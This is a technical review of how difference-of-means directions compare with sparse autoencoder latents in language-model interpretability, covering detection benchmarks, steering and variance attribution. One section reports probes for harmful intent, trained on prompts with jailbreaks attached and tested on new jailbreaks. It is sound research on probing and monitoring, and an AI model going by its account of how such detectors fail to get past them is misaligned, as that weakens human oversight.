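| Word counts | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 | 1.9 |
| Latent chosen by its label | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.695 | 0.7 |

The latent chosen by its label does far worse than the difference of means. Choosing the latent with training data closes 90% of the gap, but the difference of means still leads by 0.014 to 0.035 at all four layers.

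The linear probe is a logistic regression trained on individual tokens. In principle it could correct for interference, much as the linear discriminant does, but on average it did no better than the difference of means. Either there was little interference to remove, or the training passages weren't enough to learn the correction.

The d' values are only illustrative because they depend on the groups being Gaussian and every concept having the same d'. If half the concepts had a d' of 4 and the other half 1.7, the mean AUROC would still be 0.942, but the mean d' would be 2.85.

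Concepts seem to vary a lot in how well each method separates them. Wu and colleagues also measured F1 after adding 3,600 negatives, which left the concept in only about 1% of passages. The latents chosen by label scored 0.24 to 0.32, whereas a d' of 0.7 for every concept would give at most about 0.06. Probably some of these latents work well and others hardly at all. A mean AUROC of 0.695 would result if 39% of them separated their groups perfectly and the rest were useless. The difference of means scored 0.71 to 0.79, also well above the maximum of 0.38 for a uniform d' of 2.2. The F1 scores may instead be high because the extra negatives are easier than the hard ones.

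Silent latents make the conversion even less reliable. With the strengths from the earlier examples, a latent that fires on 83% of passages with the concept and on no others would have an AUROC of about 0.92 and a d' of 2.8. The latents chosen with training data have a similar AUROC, so the difference of means could have the higher AUROC while the latents have the higher d'. Firing rates for each group would show whether this is the case, but the benchmark's published results don't include them.

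### What else separates the passages

Some of the separation may come from writing style rather than the concepts. GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages with the concept, while the Gemma model under test wrote the ordinary negatives, so a direction for GPT-4o-mini's style would help distinguish the two. It wouldn't help with the hard negatives, which GPT-4o-mini also wrote.

Genre could also help separate the positives from the ordinary negatives. The positives answer instructions from the concept's own genre (text, code or mathematics), while the ordinary negatives are 70% text, 15% code and 15% mathematics. Against these negatives, a score that only detected the concept's genre would have an AUROC of 0.925 for a concept that occurs in code and 0.65 for one that occurs in text.

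Counting words gave an AUROC of 0.914, almost as high as that of the latents chosen with training data. Wu and colleagues attribute this to statistical biases in text that language models generate.

A difference of means can combine the concept with style and genre, whereas a single latent is less able to. The difference of means scores 0.025 higher on the benchmark, and this might be entirely because it also picks up style and genre, which make it a less pure measure of the concept.

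### Labels, models and pooling

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's descriptions often focus on individual tokens and miss abstract concepts. Some descriptions are also wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a latent with an AUROC of 0.989 on a task about Italy. Its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so anyone choosing latents by description would have overlooked it.

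The benchmark also tested the instruction-tuned 2B model with autoencoders that came from its base version. This mismatch probably doesn't explain the latents' weak results. The 9B autoencoders came from the instruction-tuned model, yet latents chosen by label did worse than on the 2B model, and latents chosen with training data did about the same.

The paper's inconsistency about pooling could matter more. Wu and colleagues chose latents by their maximum value over a passage's tokens. If they scored the test passages by the mean, they chose latents using a different score from the one they tested. Averaging also probably favours the difference of means, because interference that varies from token to token partly cancels out. Averaging helps a latent less, since its threshold already sets its activation to zero on most tokens.

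*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) tested autoencoder units as concept detectors for images and text, and found that they performed similarly whatever share of the strongest activations it used. It suggests that the sparsity penalty suppresses weak responses and shrinks strong ones, which reduces the contrast between strong and moderate activations. If this also holds for the Gemma Scope latents, the choice of pooling should matter less for them than for the difference of means.

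In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut *AXBENCH*. They labelled latents using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it fired and predicted the tag when this share passed a threshold. They then removed latents that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output and kept the 50 best-matching pairs of latents and tags.

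On several forums, steering Gemma-2-9B with these latents worked about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but not as well as prompting. In *AXBENCH*, LoRA had scored about 0.6 out of 2 on this model, and latents 0.14 to 0.19. Random latents with their Neuronpedia labels again steered poorly, which suggests that the labels partly explain the low latent scores in *AXBENCH*. But Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the concepts that best suited their latents, whereas Wu and colleagues sampled concepts without checking how well the latents matched them.

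The rebuttal doesn't rerun the detection test, and steering results don't show how well latents detect concepts. In *AXBENCH*, latents chosen with training data detected concepts far better than latents chosen by label, but steered slightly worse (0.157 against 0.165). Jørgensen and Hansen's matching score also gives false positives much more weight than misses, because it is an F1 score calculated as if only one post in 1,000 had the tag. A latent that fires only on the most obvious baseball posts could therefore score well.

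### Classifiers that combine latents

A classifier that combines several latents might catch cases that a single latent misses. Kantamneni and colleagues tested such classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. They took Gemma-2-9B's activation after layer 20 at the last token of each prompt, then trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose means differed most between the two groups.

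This was compared with five methods that used the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. None of these is a difference of means, so the results are only indirect evidence for our comparison. In *AXBENCH*, at least, logistic regression and the difference of means performed almost equally well on average.

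For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method with the best AUROC on validation data, first from the five baselines and then from the baselines plus the autoencoder classifiers. With up to 1,024 training examples, they picked an autoencoder classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding these classifiers to the options slightly lowered the average AUROC on test data. Adding them also brought no meaningful gain with as few as two training examples or when one group made up only 5% of the data.

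Kantamneni and colleagues compared one autoencoder classifier directly with logistic regression for wrong labels and shifted test data, because the validation data would have been misleading. Logistic regression did better on average in both cases.

The difference of means would have been a useful baseline for wrong labels. If a random share q of the labels is wrong in each of two equal groups, each group's mean moves towards the other, and the expected difference becomes

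(1 − 2q)δ

Wrong labels leave the direction the same and only increase sampling error relative to the signal. If 20% of labels are wrong, the estimated direction should be roughly as accurate as one estimated from 36% as many examples, all correctly labelled.

The shifted data also showed that some latents respond narrowly. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 in French ones. It didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

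Kantamneni and colleagues also tried removing latents that a language model classified as irrelevant to the task. On two tasks, this raised AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it, so irrelevant latents were not the main cause of the drop.

### The effect of pooling on the comparison

An earlier Anthropic study found a small advantage for classifiers trained on latents, but Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that a weak baseline could explain it. The Anthropic study took each latent's maximum over all tokens and did the same for each coordinate of the raw activations, which gives the baseline poor inputs.

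Kantamneni and colleagues compared ways of pooling across tokens on a sample of up to 60 tasks. Using only the last token, sparse autoencoder latents beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks, which must be a single task. Using each latent's maximum over all tokens, they beat last-token baselines on 19.6%. This fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also combine tokens, using a probe that learns how much weight to give each one. More than half of the apparent advantage therefore came from giving the latents access to more of the text than the baselines.

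### Do newer autoencoders detect concepts better?

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compare autoencoders mainly with each other in *SAEBench*. They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven types and tested classifiers that used one, two or five latents. Matryoshka autoencoders did best, which fits the earlier argument that hedging harms detection less than absorption does. Karvonen and colleagues also note that simpler baselines outperform autoencoders on several of the benchmark's tasks.

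Kantamneni and colleagues found much less difference between designs on their own 113 tasks. They tested eight architectures, including Matryoshka, and newer ones showed only a slight, statistically insignificant improvement. However, their classifiers used 16 latents, which could compensate for absorption, so a test with one latent would be more sensitive to it.

*SAEBench* later added the 113 tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports an accuracy on them of 0.763 with one latent and 0.800 with five, for a Gemma Scope autoencoder with 65,000 latents. If the two groups are Gaussian with equal size and variance, the best possible accuracy is Φ(d'/2), so these figures correspond to a d' of about 1.4 and 1.7. But a latent that never fires on the group without the concept and misses 47% of the group with it would also have an accuracy of about 0.763.

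These scores are precise enough to show small improvements. Repeating the test on the same autoencoder with different random seeds changed them by 0.001 to 0.002, and the paper estimates that a difference of 0.008 is reliable with five latents. In the original test, which had five datasets, differences of up to 0.035 with one latent could be noise. Even with 113 tasks, it was hard to distinguish variants of the same architecture by their scores.

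*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used the 113 tasks to test a new training method on a Pythia model. It compared the new autoencoder with an ordinary one that had almost the same sparsity and reconstruction error. With five latents, the new autoencoder's AUROC was 0.004 lower (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.007 lower). The result comes from only one pair of autoencoders, but it gives no sign that the new method concentrates concepts in fewer latents.

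*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) comes close to including the missing baseline. It tests classifiers on latents alongside a score based on an activation's cosine similarity to each group's mean. Subtracting one similarity from the other is the same as rescaling the activation and both means to length one, then projecting the activation onto the difference between the means. The paper leaves the ordinary difference of means and the linear discriminant to future work.

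### Harmful intent and information lost in reconstruction

A classifier can only use information that the autoencoder keeps. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with probes for harmful intent in prompts to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The training data combined harmful requests from one dataset with harmless ones from another. Some harmful requests had jailbreaks attached, which are additions meant to make the model comply. Other prompts contained a harmful request but asked for something harmless, such as the number of words in it. A separate test set used different datasets and new jailbreaks to see whether the probes would transfer.

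A linear probe on the residual stream had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the transfer set. No single latent could fit even the training data. Smith and colleagues say in their summary that about 20 latents were needed to fit it, although their detailed results suggest that five or more closed most of the gap. The multi-latent classifiers were nearly perfect on new examples of the same kind, but transferred less well than the linear probe.

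Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a classifier with only a few latents has less capacity to learn irrelevant patterns. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

They also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation, which includes the contributions of all the latents. These probes scored lower than those trained on the original activations, by less than 0.002 on the training and test data and by 0.048 on the transfer set. If these are differences in AUROC, as seems likely, the transfer result fell from about 0.999 to 0.951. For Gaussian groups, d' would fall from about 4.4 to 2.3.

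This suggests that the reconstruction error ε contains information that helps identify harmful intent in new kinds of prompt. If ε also varies a lot along the difference of means, the latents won't explain all the scatter.

Smith and colleagues suggest that the results with few latents may be weak because the model doesn't represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few features. They also suggest that the model may do so, but that the autoencoder missed some of those features or learned them badly. In the first case, even a perfect autoencoder would have no single latent for harmful intent. A dense direction could still work well because it can combine many features, such as violence, deception and illegality. Combining features increases the spread of scores when the features are irrelevant to the concept, but helps when they are part of it.

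The latents did help clean the data. One that responded to question marks separated the harmful and harmless prompts well, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before training the final probes. Removing them probably improved the linear probe's transfer as well.

### A favourable case with personal data

In Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), classifiers that used latents transferred better than classifiers that used raw activations. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built a system that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. It trained the classifiers on synthetic messages in English and Japanese for privacy reasons, then tested them on real ones.

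The classifiers took as input either raw activations from layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B or the 32,768 latents of an autoencoder trained on that layer. The classifier on latents found more of the personal data in real messages, and its performance dropped less between synthetic and real messages. It also did better when some training labels were wrong. The main exception was English-only data, on which the classifier on raw activations did better.

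Goodfire used a random forest for the latents and boosted decision trees for the raw activations. Both methods split the data on one input at a time, which suits latents better than raw coordinates. Goodfire also tried logistic regression but chose the classifier that worked best for each kind of input. If it chose them using synthetic data, another classifier might have transferred better.

This can't explain the whole advantage, because Goodfire also tested probes that used attention to combine information from different tokens. These transferred better than the decision trees on raw activations, but less well than the random forest on latents.

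Goodfire suggests that its relatively small dictionary may have helped by limiting splitting. Its dictionary had 8 times as many latents as the activations have dimensions, compared with 32 times in most earlier work. Other possible reasons are the use of Japanese, the unusually large difference between synthetic and real messages, and the task, which was to classify individual tokens instead of whole prompts.

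The study doesn't test difference-of-means probes, and its classifiers could use any combination of latents. Its results are evidence that latents can be good inputs for a classifier, but not that any single latent has a narrow spread.

### Wrong labels and unknown concepts

All of these benchmarks treat the given labels as correct. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, based on the CoLA dataset, was to judge whether sentences are grammatical. A latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text had an AUROC of only 0.76, but many of the sentences labelled grammatical on which it fired were in fact ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and their majority verdict differed from the original label on 25% of them.

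On the sentences with apparently wrong labels, the single latent did better than a classifier with 128 latents or logistic regression on the raw activations. Both had learned from the wrong labels, while the latent's directions came from unlabelled text. A latent can therefore measure a concept better than its AUROC suggests.

*Position* (2025) argues that benchmarks like these test autoencoders on the wrong kind of task. In detection and steering, researchers choose the concept beforehand and can collect labelled examples of it. The paper accepts that autoencoders may be less effective for these tasks, but argues that they are especially useful for finding concepts nobody has thought of. For example, they could reveal an unexpected property of text that biases a model's output.

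The question marks in the harmful-intent data are a small example. Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar when classifying texts as written by a person or a language model. One latent had an AUROC of 0.82 although it mostly responded to punctuation, because the model-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop.

A logistic regression classifier can also reveal such patterns without an autoencoder. Kantamneni and colleagues ran theirs on 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that it, too, responded most strongly to punctuation. But this only shows what dominates the classifier's score, whereas an autoencoder can separate several contributions. That could help explain the scatter along a difference of means, because nobody knows beforehand which features cause it.

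## Decomposition studies: can latents explain the spread along a difference-of-means direction

The detection benchmarks are relevant to narrowing. Attribution depends instead on whether latents explain the spread along the difference-of-means direction, regardless of how well they detect the concept themselves.

### Dividing the variance between latents

Taking the dot product of w with the autoencoder's reconstruction plus its error gives the identity from the first section,

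w·h = Σᵢ cᵢfᵢ + w·b_dec + w·ε

where cᵢ = w·dᵢ is now the overlap between w and latent i's decoder column. The constant shifts every score equally, so the variance within a group is

Σᵢ cᵢ²Var(fᵢ) + 2Σᵢ<ⱼ cᵢcⱼCov(fᵢ, fⱼ) + Var(w·ε) + 2Σᵢ cᵢCov(fᵢ, w·ε)

This is the earlier variance formula with latents in place of features, plus a term for any covariance between the latents and the reconstruction error. With 16,384 latents, the second sum has 134 million terms, too many to inspect. A latent's share of the variance summarizes them by including half of every covariance term in which the latent appears. This share equals cᵢCov(fᵢ, w·h) / Var(w·h), so computing it takes only one covariance per latent.

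The gap between the group means splits the same way. Latent i contributes cᵢ times the difference in its mean activation between the groups, and the error contributes the rest.

In an example with invented numbers, three latents respond to sport, money and injury. In sport articles, the mean activation is higher by 3.6 for the sport latent and by 1.6 for the money latent, while the injury latent has the same mean in both groups. The variances and covariances are also the same in both groups. The sport latent has a covariance of −0.5 with the money latent and 0.5 with the injury latent. The money and injury latents are uncorrelated, and the error is uncorrelated with all three latents.

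| Source | Overlap with w | Variance of activation | Own variance term | Half of covariance terms | Share of variance | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | −0.045 | 38% | 81% |
| Money | 0.4 | 4 | 0.64 | −0.18 | 23% | 16% |
| Injury | 0.3 | 4 | 0.36 | 0.135 | 25% | 0% |
| Reconstruction error | – | – | 0.28 | 0 | 14% | 3% |

The total variance is 2.00 and the gap is 4.0, so d' is 2.8. Money has a larger variance term than injury but a smaller share, because its covariance with sport is negative.

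A latent's share of the variance can differ from the amount the variance falls when that latent is removed. Subtracting the injury latent's contribution from every score lowers the variance by 32%, while subtracting the money latent's contribution lowers it by only 14%. Removing injury also raises d' to 3.4, but removing money lowers it to 2.6, because money helps to tell the groups apart. Whether to remove money therefore depends on whether we want the best separation or a score that measures only sport.

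If an article's score is the mean of its token scores, the identity holds with each latent's mean activation. If the score is the maximum, the identity holds only at the highest-scoring token, so we need each latent's activation at that token, not its maximum over the article.

### A truth probe split into latents

Nobody seems to have published this division of variance for a difference-of-means direction. The closest work is *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), which applied the identity to a linear probe for truth in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, using a Gemma Scope autoencoder with 16,384 latents at layer 20. The model was instructed to answer factual questions incorrectly.

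They first ranked the latents by the size of cᵢ. This ranking ignores activations, so the top latent could be one that never fires and therefore explains none of the spread. They also gave each latent a weight between 0 and 1 and trained the weights to reproduce the probe's score from as few latents as possible. After training, thirty latents had a weight above 0.5.

That second list is close to what we need for attribution, but it comes from fitting the whole score. Such a fit gives weight to latents that separate the groups as well as latents that explain the spread within them. In the constructed example, it would favour sport over injury even if we only wanted to explain the spread.

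Tiwari and colleagues mainly wanted to know which latents affect the model's answers. Removing the 16 latents with the largest overlaps changed 6% of answers, while removing 16 from the fitted list changed 18%. They also ranked latents by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Removing latents that ranked high for overlap but not for sensitivity shifted the probe's score by 24% but changed only 6% of answers. Removing an equal number that ranked high for both shifted the score by 5% and changed 13% of answers. So even latents that correctly explain the scatter may have little effect on what the model does.

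The reconstructions had an average cosine of 0.89 with the original activations and a normalized squared error of 0.21. We can't determine the error's share of the variance along w from these figures because they cover all dimensions, and the error could be larger or smaller along w. They also appear to be relative to the activation's full squared length, which includes the mean. If the mean made up half of that squared length, an error of 0.21 could be as much as 42% of the variance.

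*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) separates the error into a linear and a nonlinear part. Error structured this way could covary with the latents, unlike the error in the example above. An attribution study should therefore report the covariance between the error and the latents, since a large value would make the latents' shares harder to interpret.

The same division works for any linear score. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) uses it to find which latents tend to raise another latent's value before thresholding. We could also divide the spread of a sport latent this way and check whether money and injury account for less of it than they do of the spread along the difference of means.

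### Shares that depend on the training run

Two autoencoders can reconstruct the activations equally well but attribute the spread to different latents. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives a simple linear case, in which rotating the decoder columns and the latents together leaves every reconstruction unchanged. Suppose two latents have orthogonal decoder columns and uncorrelated activations, and w points along the first column. The first latent then accounts for all of the variance along w. After a 45-degree rotation, each latent accounts for half. The sparsity penalty rules out many such rotations, but concepts that split across several latents show that more than one sparse description can still be available.

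In some models, extremely large values called massive activations can put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction, the first principal component. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that different training runs reconstructed this component from different latents. On average, 47 of the 50 most important latents in one run had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents.

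With 4,096 dimensions and the remaining variance spread evenly, a cosine of only 0.01 between w and this component would make the component contribute about 400 times as much variance to the score as everything else. An attribution study would then produce a list of latents that mostly reflects the training run.

Reconstruction quality doesn't reveal the problem. One dictionary explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. Error could therefore account for about a third of the spread along a direction at right angles to that component. Delisle and Tan address this by removing the component before training the autoencoder and adding it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 latents that reappeared in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

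Attribution also needs a baseline, because the shares add up to the total for any dictionary. The principal components of the within-group covariance are a natural choice because they are uncorrelated within the group, so the variance along w divides among them without covariance terms or reconstruction error. If a few latents account for no more of the variance than a few principal components do, the autoencoder's only advantage would be that its latents are easier to interpret.

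### Passing the direction itself through an autoencoder

Most published work decomposes the direction δ instead of the scores. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* that feeding δ into the encoder as if it were an activation gives misleading results. Their main example was a difference of means for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, computed from 340 pairs of prompts. They used the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and a Gemma Scope autoencoder at layer 14.

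The first problem is that δ has a much smaller norm than the activations the autoencoder was trained on, so the encoder's bias largely determines which latents fire. When Mayne and colleagues encoded a vector of zeros, they got almost the same result as for δ. The strongest latent had a value of 89 for the zero vector and 95 for δ, and the second strongest had 35.9 and 36.3.

Making δ longer doesn't solve this. Real activations share a large component whatever the text. For example, they project strongly and negatively onto the strongest latent's direction, and a bias of 86 cancels this, so the latent is normally near zero. Subtracting one group's mean from the other removes the shared component, so the bias has nothing to cancel and the latent fires.

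The second problem is that latent activations can't be negative. Of the latents that fired on either set of prompts, 51.2% fired more strongly on the prompts without corrigibility. These latents should have negative coefficients in δ, but the encoder sets them to zero. Their negative contributions can also activate unrelated latents. For example, one latent that fired on the prompts without corrigibility had a decoder column almost opposite to that of a second latent, with a cosine of −0.82. The second latent rarely fired on any of the prompts, but it appeared in the decomposition of δ because subtracting the first latent's decoder column is similar to adding the second's.

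Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding each activation first and taking the difference afterwards. Averaging the decomposition of h over each group and subtracting gives

δ = Σᵢ Δfᵢdᵢ + Δε

where Δfᵢ is the difference in latent i's mean activation and Δε is the difference in the mean error. This solves the first problem because the encoder only receives real activations, for which its bias is appropriate. The decoder's constant cancels in the subtraction. It also deals with the second problem, since Δfᵢ can be negative. The drawback is that each pair needs two reconstructions, each with its own error. Mayne and colleagues left testing to future work, although the baseline in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* that uses only mean differences between latents follows the same order.

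Even a correct decomposition of δ doesn't explain the scatter. In the constructed example, injury is equally common in both groups, so its Δf is zero and it doesn't appear in δ, but it causes a quarter of the variance. Decomposing δ can reveal confounded features, but interference from balanced features only shows up in the scores of individual articles.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) compares groups of latents with a linear probe for whether a question is answerable. Larger groups came closer to the probe's direction, which the paper treats as weak evidence that a probe combines more general latents. The evidence is weak partly because using more vectors makes it easier to approximate any direction, even a random one.

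### Amplifying the most discriminative latents

Zhao and colleagues amplify the latents with the best selection scores. They encode every example before computing a mean, as Mayne and colleagues recommend. They call the result denoised, but the other latents and the reconstruction error are still present and are smaller only relative to the amplified latents.

The table shows steering success in Llama-3.1-8B. Zhao and colleagues define this as the share of outputs that have the desired property with steering minus the share that have it without steering, so it can be negative.

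| Concept | Difference of means | With amplified latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18% | 24% |
| Corrigibility | 28% | 30% |
| Preference for immediate rewards | 12% | 18% |
| Amazon reviews | 38% | 44% |
| Political speech | 20% | 36% |
| Twitter sentiment | −2% | 2% |

The average rises from 19% to 26%, and the outputs stay about as relevant to the topic. Political speech accounts for 16 of the 40 percentage points gained across the six concepts.

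Zhao and colleagues checked that the latents they hadn't selected were mostly noise by amplifying those latents instead. Steering success usually fell, but in some cases it hardly changed. The researchers suggest that parts of a concept may lie in the unselected latents. This test used linear probes on three concepts, so it doesn't directly cover the difference of means.

These experiments measured only steering, but the same data could show whether the new direction reduces the spread within each group. The selection score is also closely related to the linear discriminant. If the latents were uncorrelated within each group, the best linear combination would weight each latent by its mean gap divided by its variance, which is proportional to Zhao and colleagues' score. They use the score to rank latents and then amplify all the selected ones equally. Using it as a weight would also remove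 the dependence on units, because multiplying a latent by a constant divides its weight by the same constant.

The number of latents also matters for attribution, because if a concept needed thousands of them, nobody could read through them all to learn what the direction contains. Zhao and colleagues tried selecting between 50 and 50,000 of the 131,072 latents in the Llama autoencoder and found no simple relationship between this number and steering performance.

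### Splitting a composite direction

Studying a single direction may not require a large general-purpose dictionary. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (September 2026), Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues trained autoencoders with only 16 latents on differences between activations. To get each difference, they paired a token's activation from the positive texts with the most similar activation from the negative texts and subtracted one from the other. About four latents were active on each difference. Because these autoencoders were trained on differences, a difference of means is a much less unusual input for them than for Gemma Scope.

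Hiramatsu and colleagues compared biomedical questions and answers with general instructions, and unsafe responses with safe ones, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B at two layers each. They scaled each difference of means to the typical length of the training vectors and passed it through the small autoencoder. The reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.97 with the original. Between 9 and 14 of the 16 latents were active, so the direction was a mixture of most of what the autoencoder had learned.

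They interpreted each decoder column by steering with it and asking a language model what had changed in the outputs. In one case, the biomedical direction split into cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease. Another language model then named the main concept that steering had added to each of 128 responses. On the biomedical data, the names were more alike for the separate columns (average similarity 0.33 to 0.46) than for the whole direction (0.14 to 0.21). The names were also more alike for the columns in three of the four cases with safety data. In the fourth, the difference-of-means direction was already narrow, and steering with it mostly added content about cyberattacks.

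Hiramatsu and colleagues kept only decoder columns with clear and consistent effects, and this selection explains part of the improvement. When they applied the same filter to 16 randomly chosen differences, at least one passed in seven cases, and those that passed beat the difference of means in five of the seven. But only 13 random differences passed in total, compared with 36 decoder columns, and the decoder columns were more consistent in six of the seven cases.

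Sparsity may not have been essential. Singular value decomposition, a standard method that finds the main directions of variation without sparsity, had higher average consistency in five of the eight cases. It found different concepts, though, and allowing it more directions didn't make its results much more detailed. Enlarging the autoencoder from 16 to 128 latents, by contrast, raised the number of usable columns from 7 to 33 in the one case tested. Hiramatsu and colleagues note that the autoencoder's decomposition isn't unique, although a second training run found broadly similar concepts.

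They also projected one component out of the composite directions, which clearly changed the models' behaviour at the earlier layers but had little or no effect at the later ones.

These results all measure the consistency of outputs, not the spread of projections. The method is more relevant to the spread than a decomposition of δ alone, because its training data varies between examples. But matching similar tokens removes much of the variation that causes the spread. Suppose each group's scores have a variance of 1 and the scores in matched pairs have a correlation of 0.8. The differences then have a variance of 0.4, compared with 2 for unrelated pairs. A property that both members of a pair share, such as the word itself, mostly cancels in the difference, so the small autoencoder would tend to miss it even if it caused most of the spread.

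### Do models respond to latent directions?

An attribution describes the model only if the latents correspond to something the model uses. Preliminary experiments, posted online as an update on ongoing work, cast some doubt on whether they do. The researchers changed activations at an early layer by various amounts and measured how far the activations near the end of the model moved.

Earlier work had found that changes have little effect until they pass a certain size, possibly because models suppress interference. If so, a change along a real feature should have an effect more easily than one along a random direction. The researchers tested this on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B. They computed differences of means between English and Mandarin, Python and Haskell, and male and female text, using thirty matched prompts for each side.

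Changes along these directions could be much smaller than random changes and still affect the later layer. Changes along the decoder columns of latents usually behaved like random ones, whether the latents were those that fired most strongly on the prompt, were chosen at random, or fired on the opposite kind of text. The pattern held with other measures of the effect and with a somewhat later starting layer.

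A reader asked whether the changes also affected the model's output. One of the researchers replied that up to about 80% of Qwen's output tokens were in Mandarin when the activation had turned by about 20 degrees, near the angle where the effect on the later layer peaked.

There are other explanations for the difference. A difference of means combines many features and points towards a group of real activations, so moving along it may produce an activation that the model processes as Mandarin. Moving along one decoder column changes a single component and may give an activation unlike any the model normally produces. A fairer test would be to move along the sum Σᵢ Δfᵢdᵢ, which equals the difference of means without the reconstruction error.

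The early layers may also have put latents at a disadvantage. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found that latents in the first half of Gemma 2 mostly detect particular input tokens and have little direct effect on the tokens the model writes. Latents with a strong effect on the output were mostly in the last third, and few latents both detected input tokens and strongly affected the output. Keeping only latents with a strong effect raised the SAE steering scores on *AXBENCH* above those of the difference of means. A latent that accounts for much of the spread because it responds to the input could therefore be a poor choice for steering.

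The reconstruction error may not have a special effect on the model either. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) changed activations along the error of ordinary autoencoders and found effects close to those of random changes with a similar covariance. But the error can hold information that a probe uses, as the harmful-intent results suggest, and it adds to the spread along w whether or not later layers respond to it.

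None of these experiments measures the spread of scores, and a direction can strongly affect the model even when projections onto it are widely scattered. But the experiments matter for interpreting any attribution of that spread to latents. If latents mostly reflect the autoencoder's training data, money and injury latents could still predict which sport articles score unusually high, but this wouldn't show that the model represents money and injury separately.
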